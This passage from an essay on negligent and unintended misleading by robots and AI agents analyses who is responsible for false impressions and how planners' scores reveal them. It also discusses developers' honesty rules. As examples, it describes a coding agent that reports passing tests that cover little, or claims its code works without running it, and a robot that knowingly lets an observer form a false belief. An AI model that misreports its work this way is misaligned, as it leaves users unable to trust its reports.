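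Fred can also be negligent while telling the truth. Suppose he correctly says that confirmed cases are falling, but doesn't consider that many listeners are unaware of a shortage of tests. Saul calls this negligent misleading. A coding agent that truthfully reports that all its tests pass, when they cover very little, does something similar. If it says its program works without having run it, it is more like Fred at the press conference. Saul's definitions are about claims, so they have to be stretched to cover a robot's tilt, but the question is still whether someone should have realised that people would probably get the wrong idea.

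It makes sense to hold the agent itself to a standard of care. A coding agent can run its program before saying that it works, and a user can reasonably expect it to, just as people expect an official to check a claim before making it. But an agent can't compensate anyone or lose its job, so when it fails to meet the standard, responsibility passes to the people who could have made it more careful.

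A designer is responsible for the false impressions that designers could reasonably foresee. It would be hard to blame the first engineers who made a robot ask "which one?" before checking whether an order was acceptable. But since Jackson and Williams published their experiments, companies that build robots this way have had a warning. Companies that build cars that stop for reasons other than yielding have had a warning too. A designer doesn't have to anticipate every strange conclusion, and would not be negligent for failing to foresee that a guest might think the tilting robot was praying.

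*The deployer*, here the hotel, can see things that the designer can't. Berzuk and colleagues note that a social robot's risks depend largely on its design combined with the setting where people use it. If guests write that they love how the robot checks everything, the manager knows about the mistake and should report it. If the robot brought medicines in a hospital, and nurses stopped checking them because the robot seemed to be checking them, the same tilt would call for much more care.

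Someone who did nothing wrong at first can also be at fault later for leaving a false impression uncorrected. Saul describes how Walter Mebane, an expert on election statistics, wrote in 2006 that a test based on the pattern of digits in vote counts was worth taking seriously as a sign of fraud. This wasn't misleading in context. After the 2020 US presidential election, people misapplied the test to claim that the result was fraudulent, and Mebane quickly published a paper explaining why it didn't apply. Saul argues that experts sometimes have a responsibility to correct misuse of their work, even when the misuse is by others.

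By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that discovers that the tilt misleads guests should do something about it, even if it could not have known earlier. It could remove the tilt or make the impression true by having the robot check the towels. A notice on the lid would be cheaper but might not be enough. Berzuk and colleagues argue that people may keep responding to a robot as though it were alive even when they know how it works.

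### Foreseen but not intended

It is harder to claim that a false impression was unforeseen when the robot has an observer model. In the example of the robot going round the spill to cup A, the observer gives cup A a probability of 12% if the robot turns at Q and 97% if it takes the far side. Suppose the far side is slightly rough, so that this route takes 12.5 units instead of 12. The robot calculates all of this and goes through Q to save half a unit.

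The robot would have gone the same way if nobody had been watching, so the false belief was a side effect and, in the narrow sense, unintended. But the robot's software had predicted the belief, so it wasn't inadvertent. The robot is like the person who sees the thief at the window and carries on folding shirts. Saul's word "negligent" no longer fits well, since negligence is a failure to consider what people will think. "Reckless" would be closer if the false belief could do serious harm.

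If a planner chose the robot's route, investigators can check whether a false belief was a side effect or the aim by running the planner again with the observer's belief removed from its score. If the robot still takes the same route, it was only saving effort. If it takes a different one, the effect on the observer had influenced its original choice, and investigators can look at the score to see whether it rewarded true beliefs or false ones.

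The score also shows how much the designers cared about misleading the observer. If the robot's reward includes *w* times the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the truth, the far side gains about 2.1 × *w* over Q but loses 0.5 in effort, so the robot will take the clear route if *w* is more than about 0.24. A designer who sets *w* to 0.1 has decided, knowingly or not, that the observer's mistake matters less than half a unit of effort. That may be reasonable for two cups on a table, but not for a car approaching a crossing.

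Agents trained on ratings are harder to examine because they may have no separate term for what people believe. The towel robot's software predicts only ratings. Its designers can truthfully say that it never predicted the false belief, but they chose what it would predict.

### Developers' rules and the law

AI developers' published honesty standards for their models mostly concern intent. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should never try to create false impressions, whether through statements, actions or misleading implicature. The word "try" limits this rule to deliberate attempts, so it doesn't cover an action that misleads inadvertently. Claude should also volunteer information that a user would probably want, which would prevent some unintended false impressions.

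In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, told the assistant in similar terms not to mislead users by making intentionally false statements or deliberately withholding important information. That wording predates the October 2026 edition and may have changed.

According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), the European Union's AI Act bans the sale or use of systems with deceptive techniques only if those techniques materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. For that research, Starace and colleagues propose safeguards based on how much harm a deceptive technique could do, whatever the researcher intends, much as laboratories handle a virus according to how dangerous it is.

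Developers could apply a rule against negligent misleading to unintended false impressions. An agent that truthfully reports that all its tests pass, without considering what the user will conclude, isn't trying to create a false impression. The rule would still require it to say what the tests didn't cover, and to take more care over this for a hospital's dosage calculator than for a page of holiday photographs.
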